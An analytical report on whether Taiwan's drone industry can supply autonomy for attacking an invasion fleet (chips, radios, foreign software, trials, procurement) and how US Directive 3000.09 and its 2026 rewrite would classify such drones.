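The argument holds for jamming of the control link, which an autonomous drone does not need, but not for guns and lasers, which can destroy an autonomous drone as easily as a piloted one. Most of Russia's Geran attack drones need no pilot, yet a type of interceptor drone that costs $15,000 has shot down thousands of them in Ukraine, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Their salvo estimate assumes attack drones like the Geran. Better guns and interceptors would be a reason to buy more drones, decoys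 or faster missiles, whatever software the drones carried.

The paper also warns of an arms race in autonomous weapons and defenses against them, which China might win because it can make drones more cheaply and in larger numbers. The Diplomat, citing other analysts, makes a similar argument and adds that Taiwan would have to disperse its drones early in a crisis to protect them, which Beijing might mistake for preparations to attack. The Belfer paper still considers fully autonomous weapons necessary for an American defense of Taiwan. Restraint might not prevent the race, since CNAS judged in 2024 that China was already better placed than the US or Taiwan to use drones in such a war.

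The paper puts fully autonomous weapons at least five years away, but by that it means weapons that would carry out whole missions and apply the law of war by themselves. An outer-zone drone would only have to find a ship inside an area that people had chosen. The paper's timeline of events ends in December 2024, and less than a year later Ukraine was recovering V2U drones that had no link to an operator. In a blockade, which the paper describes as China's most likely strategy, it predicts that Washington would limit fully autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines.

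## Whether Taiwan's industry can supply the autonomy

Much of the autonomy in the CNAS plan is fairly simple, and Ukrainian firms already sell terminal guidance for $100 or less per drone. But Taiwan's drone makers still buy many of the processors, radios and programs for autonomy abroad, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and its electronics companies build products from phones to servers.

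DSET, the government-funded research institute that helped CNAS with its Hellscape report, interviewed drone companies and others in the supply chain for its own 2025 report. The extract in The Diplomat's *US-Taiwan Defense Partnership 2.0* (2025) says Taiwan doesn't make enough flight-control chips, vision chips or secure video links. It also lists swarms for reconnaissance and autonomous targeting among the gaps in Taiwan's drone fleet.

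Seventeen months later, the list had hardly changed. Taiwan still buys "three chips and two software" overseas, according to a new DSET report summarized in Focus Taiwan's *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026). The chips are for flight control, communications, and satellite positioning and imaging. One kind of software flies the drone with the help of AI, and the other runs autonomous missions and ground control stations. DSET wants more public money for these parts, which gives it a reason to stress the gaps, but drone makers describe some of the same gaps.

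### Processors

According to a 2025 briefing from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, drone makers in the US, Europe, Japan and South Korea buy their processors for onboard AI from Nvidia or Qualcomm, both American companies, while China's DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has switched to its own chip. The Taiwanese company Coretronic, which has military contracts, told DIGITIMES in 2024 that it bought 90 percent of its key components in Taiwan but still relied on Qualcomm chips, which raised its costs. Taiwan News reports that few Taiwanese firms design chips specifically for drones, and that foreign chips are expensive and not tailored to this use.

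Taiwanese companies are starting to offer alternatives. In 2026, MediaTek and Elan showed drone applications at Computex, Taipei's computer fair. DIGITIMES reports that Himax, Ene and MicroIP, which specializes in image-recognition AI, have also found drone-industry partners, and that some chipmakers have begun shipping. A drone maker that switches to one of these chips still has to adapt and retest its software.

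Dependence on American processors is a smaller weakness than it sounds, because TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, manufactures many of them, and Taiwan could easily stockpile such small parts.

Making advanced chips does little to help Taiwan develop the software for autonomous drones. TSMC manufactures chips that customers such as Nvidia design, and neither company needs to know how to recognize a landing craft in haze to do that work. To develop software that finds landing craft, engineers need thousands of pictures of ships, and they need to fly drones over water, see where the program goes wrong and correct it. Ukraine has no advanced chip factories, but its firms developed cheap guidance modules because they could test each version at the front within days.

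Drones also don't need the most advanced chips. Pixel lock only compares small patches of an image, and Russia's V2U runs an older neural network. A more efficient processor would save some battery power and weight, but the drone would still fail to recognize a ferry if its software had never been trained to identify one.

### Sensors, flight controllers and radios

Taiwan has long experience with ordinary cameras but less with infrared ones. DIGITIMES reports that PixArt Imaging, which began with image chips, has been expanding into thermal imaging. But Taiwanese companies still hope to license infrared cameras from American firms or build them together, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Defense Commercial Drones*.

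One Taiwanese manufacturer bought its stabilized camera mount, with optical and thermal sensors, from Latvia. AmCham Taiwan's *Rushing to Localize the Drone Supply Chain* (2024) reports that the mount could lock onto an object 3 km away and follow it. Ukrainian modules lock on at 500 m to 2 km. The mount only keeps the camera pointed at the object, so the manufacturer would need further software to steer the drone into a ship, which it hoped to do with a larger model.

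Inertial sensors don't appear on DSET's list, but that may be because cheap ones are easy to buy, not because Taiwan makes good ones. By the earlier estimate, a drone that combined cheap sensors of the kind used in phones with a compass and an airspeed sensor would get close enough to find the fleet. Navigation-grade gyroscopes would be harder to obtain because many governments restrict their export, but only a few large drones and boats would need them.

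Taiwan makes and exports flight controllers, the boards that read a drone's inertial sensors, barometer and GPS and keep it steady. Taiwanese companies steadily supply them, along with motors, batteries and airframes, to drone firms in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Samara Duerr, an analyst at DSET, quoted in the Taipei Times from another outlet's report. DIGITIMES reports that Myson Century, which is bidding for military contracts, says it makes more than 70 percent of its own components, including the flight-control and GPS modules.

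The chips on the boards often come from outside Taiwan. Thunder Tiger, which builds military drones and boats, told Domino Theory that it gets its flight-control chips from the European company STMicroelectronics, which sends some of them to China for packaging.

Overall figures for self-sufficiency are a poor guide to whether Taiwan can supply the autonomy its drones need. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, estimates that Taiwan could already supply 70 to 80 percent of its drone components in 2023–24. But a drone can have an even higher share of Taiwanese components and still depend on a foreign company for its processor, radio and route-planning software. China remains the main source of battery cells and rare-earth magnets, which limits how many drones Taiwan could build in a war more than it limits how autonomous each drone could be.

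Radios are the most important hardware gap, because a better radio reduces the autonomy a drone needs. In the earlier example, the best radio cut the distance a drone had to fly without its operator from 25 km to 3 km. The International Trade Administration says Taiwanese firms want American help with long-range communication modules and military radio technology. One company that assembles complete drone systems told DSET it hoped the US would share technology "especially in optical payloads and data transmission". Taiwan's chip companies know phone and Wi-Fi radios well, but those radios are designed to work alongside other people's signals, and resisting a military jammer is much harder.

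The ministry has approved NT$326 million (about US$10 million) for seven projects to replace the foreign chips and software. DSET expects some replacements to take two to three years to reach mass production, which would be late 2028 at the earliest. The 2027 target in Chuang's *Taiwan aims to close drone supply chain gaps by 2027* therefore looks too early for at least some of them.

Taiwan spends far more than that sum on finished American drones. Ethan Kessler, who studied the industry in Taiwan, reports in the newsletter ChinaTalk that a special budget passed in May 2026 included NT$35 billion, more than 100 times as much, for 2,032 Altius drones from Anduril.

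### What autonomy adds to the price

The Fourth Law's $50 to $100 module adds 12.5 to 25 percent to the price of a $400 Ukrainian drone. Taiwan's military drones cost far more. DIGITIMES reports that Taiwan plans to buy nearly 50,000 drones of five models in 2026 and 2027 for about US$1.6 billion, an average of some $32,000 each. A $100 module would add 0.3 percent to that average, and a $1,000 module would add 3 percent. The share would be larger for the cheapest of the five models, but even then the module's price would hardly affect whether Taiwan could afford the drone.

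Sensors could add much more to the cost, particularly if outer-zone drones need radar. So could writing and testing the software, which costs the same however many drones use it. Suppose Taiwan spent $50 million on a program that recognizes ships from a drone. That would be $240 per drone if spread over the 208,200 coastal attack drones Taiwan wants, but $50,000 per drone if spread over 1,000. Taiwan's defense ministry bought only about 1,000 drones in the first half of 2024, according to Kessler, when it had hoped to have 3,200. Small orders therefore hold back software more than airframes, which a company can build one at a time and charge for individually.

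### Software from abroad

The National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology (NCSIST), Taiwan's state weapons developer, signed agreements with three foreign software companies in eight months. The table draws on announcements by Auterion (2025) and Shield AI (2026) and a Breaking Defense report about Anduril.

| Company | Agreement | Software | Results announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion | Memorandum, June 2025 | AuterionOS, an operating system for drones, and Nemesis, which coordinates swarms | None at signing |
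| Anduril | Memorandum, August 2025 | Lattice, which helps commanders direct sensors and drones | Two demonstrations with NCSIST systems |
| Shield AI | Contract, February 2026 | Hivemind, which plans routes and divides tasks among drones | Three drones searched an area together in August 2026 |

Auterion's memorandum sets out a plan to deploy "hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones in the coming years", but a memorandum usually doesn't commit anyone to deliver anything. The best evidence for the company's software comes from Ukraine. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 FPV drones with Auterion's Skynode S module, paid for by the German government, according to Janes (2026). Auterion says the module can guide a drone to its target without GPS or a radio link. Taiwan could buy a similar module for the last 5 km instead of developing one,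 but it would still have to test the module against boats.

Anduril's work in Taiwan goes beyond Lattice. NCSIST agreed in 2025 to build the company's Barracuda-500, a low-cost autonomous cruise missile, and that September the two signed another agreement to make an underwater drone together (AFP's *In first, Taiwan, US firm to make missile, underwater drone* (2025)). The same day, an NCSIST source told Janes that the institute wanted a ground-launched version of the missile for the navy, and that talks about production rights were at an early stage. A license to build a missile may not include the right to change its software.

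Shield AI has demonstrated the most so far. Shield AI (2026) reports that NCSIST engineers, with the company's help, wrote the software for the August exercise in less than three months. Three Mighty Hornet III drones each searched their own part of the area, and one found its way around a no-fly zone there. They stayed in contact throughout and landed by themselves.

The August exercise was a success for Taiwanese engineers, but it was an easy test of coordination. Because the three search sectors were fixed, each drone could have finished its search without hearing from the others. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, had promised in February that Hivemind would let drones work together "while GPS and communications are jammed", but the company does not report any jamming in the exercise.

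Having three suppliers protects Taiwan if one of them fails or leaves, but it also worsens the industry's existing compatibility problem. In *Taiwan's Drone Industry Take Off* (2026), a magazine article from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, Duerr describes the industry as many companies with incompatible systems. The auction described earlier works only if all the drones send their bids in the same format and apply the same rule, so a drone running Nemesis and another running Hivemind would need a common standard. Duerr says the government has given NCSIST the job of connecting the systems. Rupert Hammond-Chambers, who heads the US-Taiwan Business Council, notes that the institute has had trouble delivering other systems on time and on budget.

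### Two boats in Dapeng Bay

On 29 July 2026, two Thunder Tiger boats running Hivemind found another boat and drove it out of a search area without anyone steering. NCSIST and coast guard staff watched from Dapeng Bay, a sheltered lagoon in southern Taiwan. According to Shield AI (2026), the software combined radar, camera images and AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position.

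Quwa's *Taiwan’s Thunder Tiger Demonstrates Autonomous USV Teaming With Shield AI’s Hivemind* (2026) describes how Hivemind split the area in two and sent one boat to each half. When one boat detected the crewed intruder, it passed the intruder's position to the other, and the software worked out an intercept course. Thunder Tiger and Shield AI had signed their partnership only eleven weeks before the demonstration, and getting the software to work on the boats took about six weeks.

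Six weeks is fast, and it supports the optimists' view that Taiwan is good at prototypes. But Shield AI had spent years developing Hivemind, which had already run on dozens of other vehicles, so the six weeks show only how quickly Taiwan can install existing autonomy software.

The search was easy. The area covered about 2 square kilometers, or 1.4 km on a side if it was square, and an ordinary marine radar has a much longer range than that. The boats had to find only one intruder, in calm water and, as far as either account indicates, without jamming. A drone that lost its link on the way to the fleet might have to search 200 square kilometers for twenty landing ships among a hundred vessels, and Chinese ships would turn off AIS or broadcast false identities. Shield AI lists open-ocean use and larger teams as possible next steps.

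Maximilian Chen, who handles the company's government relations in Asia, told reporters that with Hivemind five boats could cover up to 8.3 times their combined search area. Software can keep boats from searching the same water twice but cannot extend their radars' range, so a gain that large must be measured against boats that search very inefficiently without it.

Thunder Tiger had already demonstrated more boats at once, but with less autonomy. In November 2025 it controlled six from one command station in the same bay (TVBS News, *Taiwan firm tests swarm control of six unmanned vessels*, 2025). A person chose the formations, and the boats held them. In November 2026 the company demonstrated its SeaShark 600 again at a marine technology fair, according to Liao's *Thunder Tiger flexes unmanned surface vessel capabilities alongside US companies* (2026).

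Taiwan could easily have the software for its drone boats before it has the boats. By Quwa's figures, Thunder Tiger builds about one hull a week and the government wants 1,320 boats, which would take the company 25 years. A second plant and rival shipbuilders would shorten that considerably, but the figures still cast doubt on Quwa's conclusion that software has replaced hulls as the main obstacle to fielding drone boats in numbers.

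### Who controls the code

In Dapeng Bay, Shield AI supplied the autonomy software and Thunder Tiger supplied the boats. The NCSIST contract goes further by giving the institute a development kit, which lets its engineers write their own programs on top of Hivemind, along with some ready-made programs from Shield AI. Taiwanese engineers can therefore change what a drone does on a mission, but the underlying platform remains an American product. NCSIST's president, Li Shih-chiang, said in August 2026 that the institute was most impressed by Shield AI's commitment to making sure it could "independently operate and employ the technology", which falls short of being able to rewrite it.

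Auterion describes its software as part of an open-source ecosystem. If Taiwan has the source code for the basic flight software, it can keep repairing that software without Auterion, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to repair the swarming software. Kessler notes that the companies keep the detailed terms of technology transfer secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Taiwan could change in any of these products.

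Taiwan would still be in a better position than a drone unit that relies on Starlink. SpaceX can cut off a satellite link at once, but software on a drone keeps running after its supplier stops supporting it, unless the supplier has built in a license check. Updating the software would be harder. If the PLA repainted its ships or hung netting over their sides, the recognition software might need retraining within a day or two, when Taiwan's connections abroad could be down. Tseng, who was selling the development kit, made the same point to AmCham Taiwan: "You don't want to go back to the U.S. during wartime" and ask for changes.

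DSET recommends agreements that leave Taiwan in charge of interfaces, updates and maintenance. For recognition software, the most valuable right would be to retrain the network on new pictures and load it onto drones without the supplier's approval. In a short war, this right would matter more than owning all the code, because nobody would rewrite flight-control software during an amphibious landing.

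### Pictures of Chinese ships and places to test

Taiwan has little combat data, and sceptics are right to see this as a weakness. Duerr told AmCham Taiwan that Ukrainian manufacturers hear from frontline units constantly and can alter their drones almost immediately. Taiwan gets some of this experience secondhand. Kunway Technology, in Chiayi, reportedly sells two models of attack quadcopter to Ukraine through Poland. Reports on how these quadcopters cope with jamming would be useful to Taiwan, but pictures of Russian trucks would not help train a drone to recognize ships.

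Taiwan may have better opportunities to photograph ships than Ukraine's experience suggests. Chinese warships operate around the island almost every day, and Taiwan's navy and coast guard follow many of them. Their crews could photograph each hull from several angles, in haze, at dusk and against the sun, with the same cameras the drones will use. The strait's heavy traffic would supply plenty of tankers, ferries and fishing boats for the other categories. Landing craft are harder to photograph, since they mostly train near the Chinese coast.

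Collecting pictures is slow work that any navy could do, and having chip factories doesn't make it easier. Developers also have to label the pictures correctly and keep adding examples of the vessels the software gets wrong.

The shortage of testing capacity is more serious. DSET found too few test sites and called for more capacity to test drones beyond the operator's sight, at sea, without satellite navigation and under electronic attack. Kessler reports that several dozen companies have moved into the drone research center in Chiayi, but limits on flight testing there still hold them back. Jamming tests are especially difficult on a crowded island, because a jammer strong enough for a realistic test can also interfere with airliners and phones. DSET therefore wants ministries to coordinate airspace, radio frequencies and safety rules.

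Flying over the sea causes problems that a test on land would miss. According to Duerr, light reflected from the strait can disrupt a drone's sensors and force it to recalibrate repeatedly, which drains the battery. AIDC's GPS-free flight in Chiayi and the university simulation of 20 aircraft were useful steps, but neither tested a drone over open water under jamming.

Taiwan's industry understands which capabilities are missing. At a seminar in Taipei on 4 August 2026, technology executives called autonomous platforms and electronic warfare crucial to effective drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Autonomous platforms, electronic warfare key to unmanned systems* (2026). Trials that combined the two would be the best way to find out which of the foreign products deserve large orders.

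### What the navy's tender asks for

Kessler reports that in December 2025 Taiwan's navy required the winner of its drone boat contract to supply boats that can swarm and have an operational range of at least 44 km.

The navy's required range of 44 km is short for a war in the strait. A boat with that range could reach ships in the middle zone but not in most of the outer zone, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want 750 km. Thunder Tiger's SeaShark 800 has a stated range of 600 km, so the navy could have asked for far more. It may have chosen 44 km because that is 24 nautical miles, the distance from shore within which a coast guard can enforce customs and immigration laws.

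Even 44 km is well beyond the range of a control link from the beach, since a 10 m mast has line of sight to a boat's antenna only out to about 17 km. Beyond that, the boats would need a relay, a satellite or enough autonomy to operate without a link. In August 2025, an Albatross reconnaissance aircraft served as a relay of sorts by guiding NCSIST's own entry, the Kuai Chi, which also carried small Mighty Hornet attack drones. This arrangement works well only while the aircraft survives.

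Six boats that hold a formation chosen by a person might satisfy the swarming requirement, or the navy might expect boats to divide targets among themselves after losing contact with the shore. Boats could meet either standard in a calm bay with every radio working. Testing jam resistance would require turning on jammers and counting how many boats still reached the right vessel.

The Kuai Chi reportedly passed tests in August 2025, while boats from Thunder Tiger and the state-backed shipbuilder CSBC were less far along. The navy set its requirements four months later, so those tests can't show that the Kuai Chi meets them. Quwa had found no confirmed order for a SeaShark as of the July demonstration.

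### Fast engineers, slow orders

Taiwan's factories have responded quickly to demand, exporting 191,373 drones in the first half of 2026, up from 3,472 in all of 2024. Taiwan's military buys much more slowly. Retired Admiral Lee Hsi-min, a former head of Taiwan's armed forces, told AmCham Taiwan that a purchase usually takes one to two years to get from proposal to budget approval, before the military acquires any drones. In that time a Ukrainian company might replace its software many times. The legislature has also made funding less certain by requiring annual approval of military drone spending instead of the six-year budget the government wanted.

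This is a particular problem for software. If the military finalizes a drone's recognition program when it signs the contract, the program may be two years old when the drone arrives and older still when a war starts. Taiwan could avoid this by buying airframes and software separately, with a contract that pays engineers to keep updating the software on drones already in storage. The drones would need processors with spare capacity, which costs much less to include at the start than to add later.

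Kessler doubts that Taiwan can produce fully homegrown drones within the next few years, though a decade might be enough, and expects it to rely on Western software until then. That seems right, but defending the strait doesn't require full independence. Terminal guidance for the last 5 km is already on sale, and NCSIST has engineers who can install autonomy software on Taiwanese aircraft. Autonomy for the outer zone will take longer because a drone there has to find ships at sea by itself, possibly with a radar. Taiwan has not yet publicly shown a cheap drone that can do this under jamming.

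## US and Taiwanese rules on weapons that choose targets

A drone that lost its link on the way to the outer zone would have to find and choose a ship by itself. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, does not forbid such a weapon, though many people believe it does. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It binds US forces but not Taiwan's, so the same drone could come under different rules depending on who launched it.

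### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public text dates from 2023, classifies weapon systems by whether an operator selects their targets, regardless of how sophisticated their software is. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further human input once someone has activated it. It is still autonomous if an operator can watch it and stop it, but the directive then calls it operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

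For drones over the strait, much depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The 2012 directive left the term undefined. The new definition includes a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a class of targets, such as landing craft, or a type, such as one model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive, writes in *Noteworthy* that this definition is the most significant clarification in the new version.

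The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock onto a target after launch, when nobody can check what they have found. These missiles find targets with a seeker, which consists of a sensor and a processor. The crew must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that chance.

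The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and munitions that an operator steers by wire. These exemptions would probably apply to an FPV drone that a pilot flies by optical fiber all the way to its target, and to the mines that multirotor drones drop in front of landing craft. The large underwater drones that would count passing ships before attacking one are harder to classify. They would lie in wait like mines, but one that then pursued a ship would better fit the definition of an autonomous weapon.

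### Why it is not a ban

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons sets out which weapons need an extra review. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) traces the belief that the directive bans such weapons to its first version. Human Rights Watch called that version "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", and some Pentagon leaders also treated it as a barrier to developing them.

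According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the directive means that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Such weapons are not banned, but they need approval before US forces can field them, and nobody has reported an approval.

The directive requires that a weapon's design allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a person in the loop, meaning someone who approves each target. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who checks that merchant ships have left a kill box, then sends 100 drones into it for two hours, has exercised judgment in this sense even if nobody sees the ships the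 drones attack.

The US government has deliberately left open how much human judgment is appropriate. It told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level changes with the circumstances, according to Just Security. This makes sense because a gun defending a ship against missiles has seconds to fire, while a drone crossing the strait has half an hour. But it is hard for outsiders to show that the Pentagon has broken such a flexible standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewritten directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

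The limits on time and place are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds on both. For a ship-hunting drone, this in effect requires a kill box. The weapon must also work against an enemy who uses realistic countermeasures. A US drone would therefore have to stay inside its box while the PLA spoofed its navigation, which is harder than getting close enough to see the fleet.

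The directive, however, calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks only to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level. In the earlier example of a nearly empty kill box, one attack in 41 was on a neutral ship, and a commander couldn't determine from the directive alone whether that is acceptable.

### The senior review and how to avoid it

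The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before US forces field it. The under secretary for research must also approve its development, and the under secretary for acquisition its fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that tests have been realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

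The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | An FPV drone with terminal guidance |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | A ship's automatic gun firing at incoming missiles |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels | The same gun on a drone boat |
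| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer |

The defensive exemptions cover attacks on equipment, not on people. The third exemption could apply to the missiles in the CNAS plan that would circle over the strait and attack aircraft to protect the minelaying drones. But an operator would have to be able to stop these missiles, so they would need a working communications link.

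The exemption for defending bases does not reasonably extend to drones sent against an invasion fleet, even if the fleet is itself considered a massed attack. The exemption covers "local defense" by weapons that an operator supervises. A drone 80 km offshore is too far away to count as local defense, and without a link no operator can supervise it.

The directive exempts covered semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review as long as they have no mode in which they are intended to choose targets. The Congressional Research Service writes loosely that these weapons need the review too. If a developer adds such a mode to an existing weapon, it does need the review. This matters for cheap drones, because the change might be only a software update. Suppose an FPV drone now gives up when it loses its locked target, and an update makes it attack the nearest boat instead. The update would turn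 the drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

Updates to an approved autonomous weapon can also trigger a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Adding landing craft to the targets of a drone approved only against warships would probably require a new review, but retraining its software because the PLA had repainted its ships probably would not, since the targets would be the same. The directive separately requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

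It is hard to tell how demanding the review is in practice. In 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Kahn, who found no evidence in 2023 that this had changed.

In a war, the Pentagon could skip the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need if any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman asks. An invasion of Taiwan would obviously qualify. Scharre describes this as effectively an escape clause and notes that under the 2012 version the officials requested the waiver together. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to have lawyers review the weapons they buy, and the waiver doesn't cover that requirement. The defense act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon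 to tell Congress about any waiver.

### What a drone may do when its link fails

The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for lost communications, which drones would face over the strait. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected. For example, it could finish an attack on a ship its pilot had marked, but it could not choose another to attack.

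The 2023 version has no such rule, but this loosens the policy less than it seems to. Under the old text, senior officials could approve a weapon that didn't meet the rule, but they had to review it first. Under the new text, a drone designed to choose its own target after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it also needs their review and approval.

The new text also lists jamming, spoofing and lost communications among the causes of "failure", and developers have to minimize the consequences of failures. The old rule was still clearer because it stated directly what the software must not do, whereas engineers have to work that out from the definitions in the new text.

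### Four drones over the strait

The table applies the 2023 definitions to drones from the earlier sections. The classifications are based on a reading of the text, since the Pentagon has not published rulings on these cases.

| Drone | Classification | Reason | Senior review for US forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot has locked onto a landing craft | Semi-autonomous | A person selected the target | No |
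| One-way drone that searches a kill box and attacks any ship | Autonomous | "Any ship" is a class of targets | Yes |
| Radar-homing drone that circles until it detects a warship's radar | Autonomous | A list of radar types is not a specific group | Yes |
| Swarm that divides up a wave of landing craft an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | The wave is a specific group | No |
| Swarm that finds its own ships and divides them up | Autonomous | No person selected the ships | Yes |

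The FPV drone is the clearest case of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive lists terminal guidance toward a selected target as a semi-autonomous function. The drone is still semi-autonomous if it loses its link. A tracking error that sends it into a neighboring boat doesn't change its classification either, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to attack. Under the directive, that strike would count as an unintended engagement.

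The one-way drone is clearly autonomous if its orders are to attack any ship. But a commander might argue that the invasion fleet is "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" and that the drone is only finishing an attack on it. That argument would be reasonable if a scout had just seen the fleet and nothing else was nearby. It gets weaker as the scout's report ages and other ships enter the area. In an example from Just Security, drones are sent after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A drone flying to the far edge of the outer zone would be relying on a report at least 27 minutes old.

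The same drone with the same software could therefore count as semi-autonomous in one launch and autonomous in another, depending on what its commander knew at the time. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 vessels in the search area were neutral, so it would be hard to claim that a person had selected only the enemy ships. The safest course for the Pentagon would be to review the drone as autonomous and then use it as either type.

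A weapon classified as semi-autonomous can also hit the wrong target. The Harpoon missile that hit the Jagvivek in 1988 would fit the definition, since the crew that launched it had fired it at another particular ship.

According to Just Security, Israel's radar-homing Harpy is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The drone would be semi-autonomous if operators had located one destroyer by its radar and sent the drone after that ship alone. But a drone that circles and waits for any radar on its list selects its own target, even if it does little more than compare pulses.

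A swarm can divide up targets and remain semi-autonomous because the directive allows a weapon to prioritize targets that a person has selected. Keeping the swarm to those targets is difficult. Landing craft would come in successive waves, and a swarm delayed by wind might meet the second wave instead of the first. If the operator had selected only the first, attacking the second would exceed the order, even though both carried Chinese troops. The operator could avoid this by selecting both waves, provided someone had seen both.

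### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December 2026, no updated text could be found in public, so it is unknown whether the Pentagon has finished one. The memorandum also required a classified annex, which may contain some of the new policy. Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

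The memorandum calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean a shorter review or more exemptions. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone in the outer zone once its link has failed, so a strict reading would rule out the drones that need autonomy most. The Pentagon would more likely count corrections made between salvos as enough, or argue that limits set before launch make later corrections unnecessary.

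Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect US troops, allies and partners if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego 2026). Shorter testing would be the most worrying of these changes for the strait, because recognition software can do well on familiar images and fail on new ones.

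The order followed a dispute in February and March between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

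Also in June, Bloomberg reported on a revision of the Pentagon's doctrine for selecting targets, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that the doctrine says people initiate actions under current rules, but foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making US policy look reckless, though it also quotes a Joint Staff spokesperson who called the revision the product of years of study. Doctrine guides how staffs plan attacks and would not by itself exempt a new drone from the senior review.

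Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law. A Senate committee has approved provisions for the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would require human judgment but don't specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a sponsor of some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". If that meant a person had to approve each target, it would rule out the outer-zone drones, but the bill as described doesn't require such approval.

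Even a vague law would make some difference, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong rules in the bill.

How well the Pentagon follows its rules may matter as much as their wording. In October a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Some of the projects surveyed were for target recognition. The 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, so a weak record on the guidelines is a reason to doubt that the Pentagon would apply the directive strictly.

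The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will add pressure to move fast. A memo of 30 November sets 31 December as the date for conferring with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment, and early January for nominating a commander (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2023 directive applies to every part of the Defense Department, so the new command would have to follow it unless the rewrite grants an exemption.

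### Whose rules apply in Taiwan

Directive 3000.09 governs only the US Defense Department, so it does not apply to Taiwan's forces when they launch an American-made drone. If US troops launched the same model from Luzon, the directive would apply to them, so a kill box could contain identical drones operating under different rules.

Washington has most of its influence before delivery. The directive requires foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through the Pentagon's existing procedures for protecting technology, and the under secretary for policy approves the department's position on each sale. Those procedures do not repeat the senior review, which, as the directive is written, covers weapons that the Pentagon develops or fields, so a drone built only for export might never go through it. US arms sales also normally come with conditions, such as using the weapons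 only for legitimate self-defense and not passing them on without permission. Washington could add a condition about autonomous modes or deliver the drone without such a mode.

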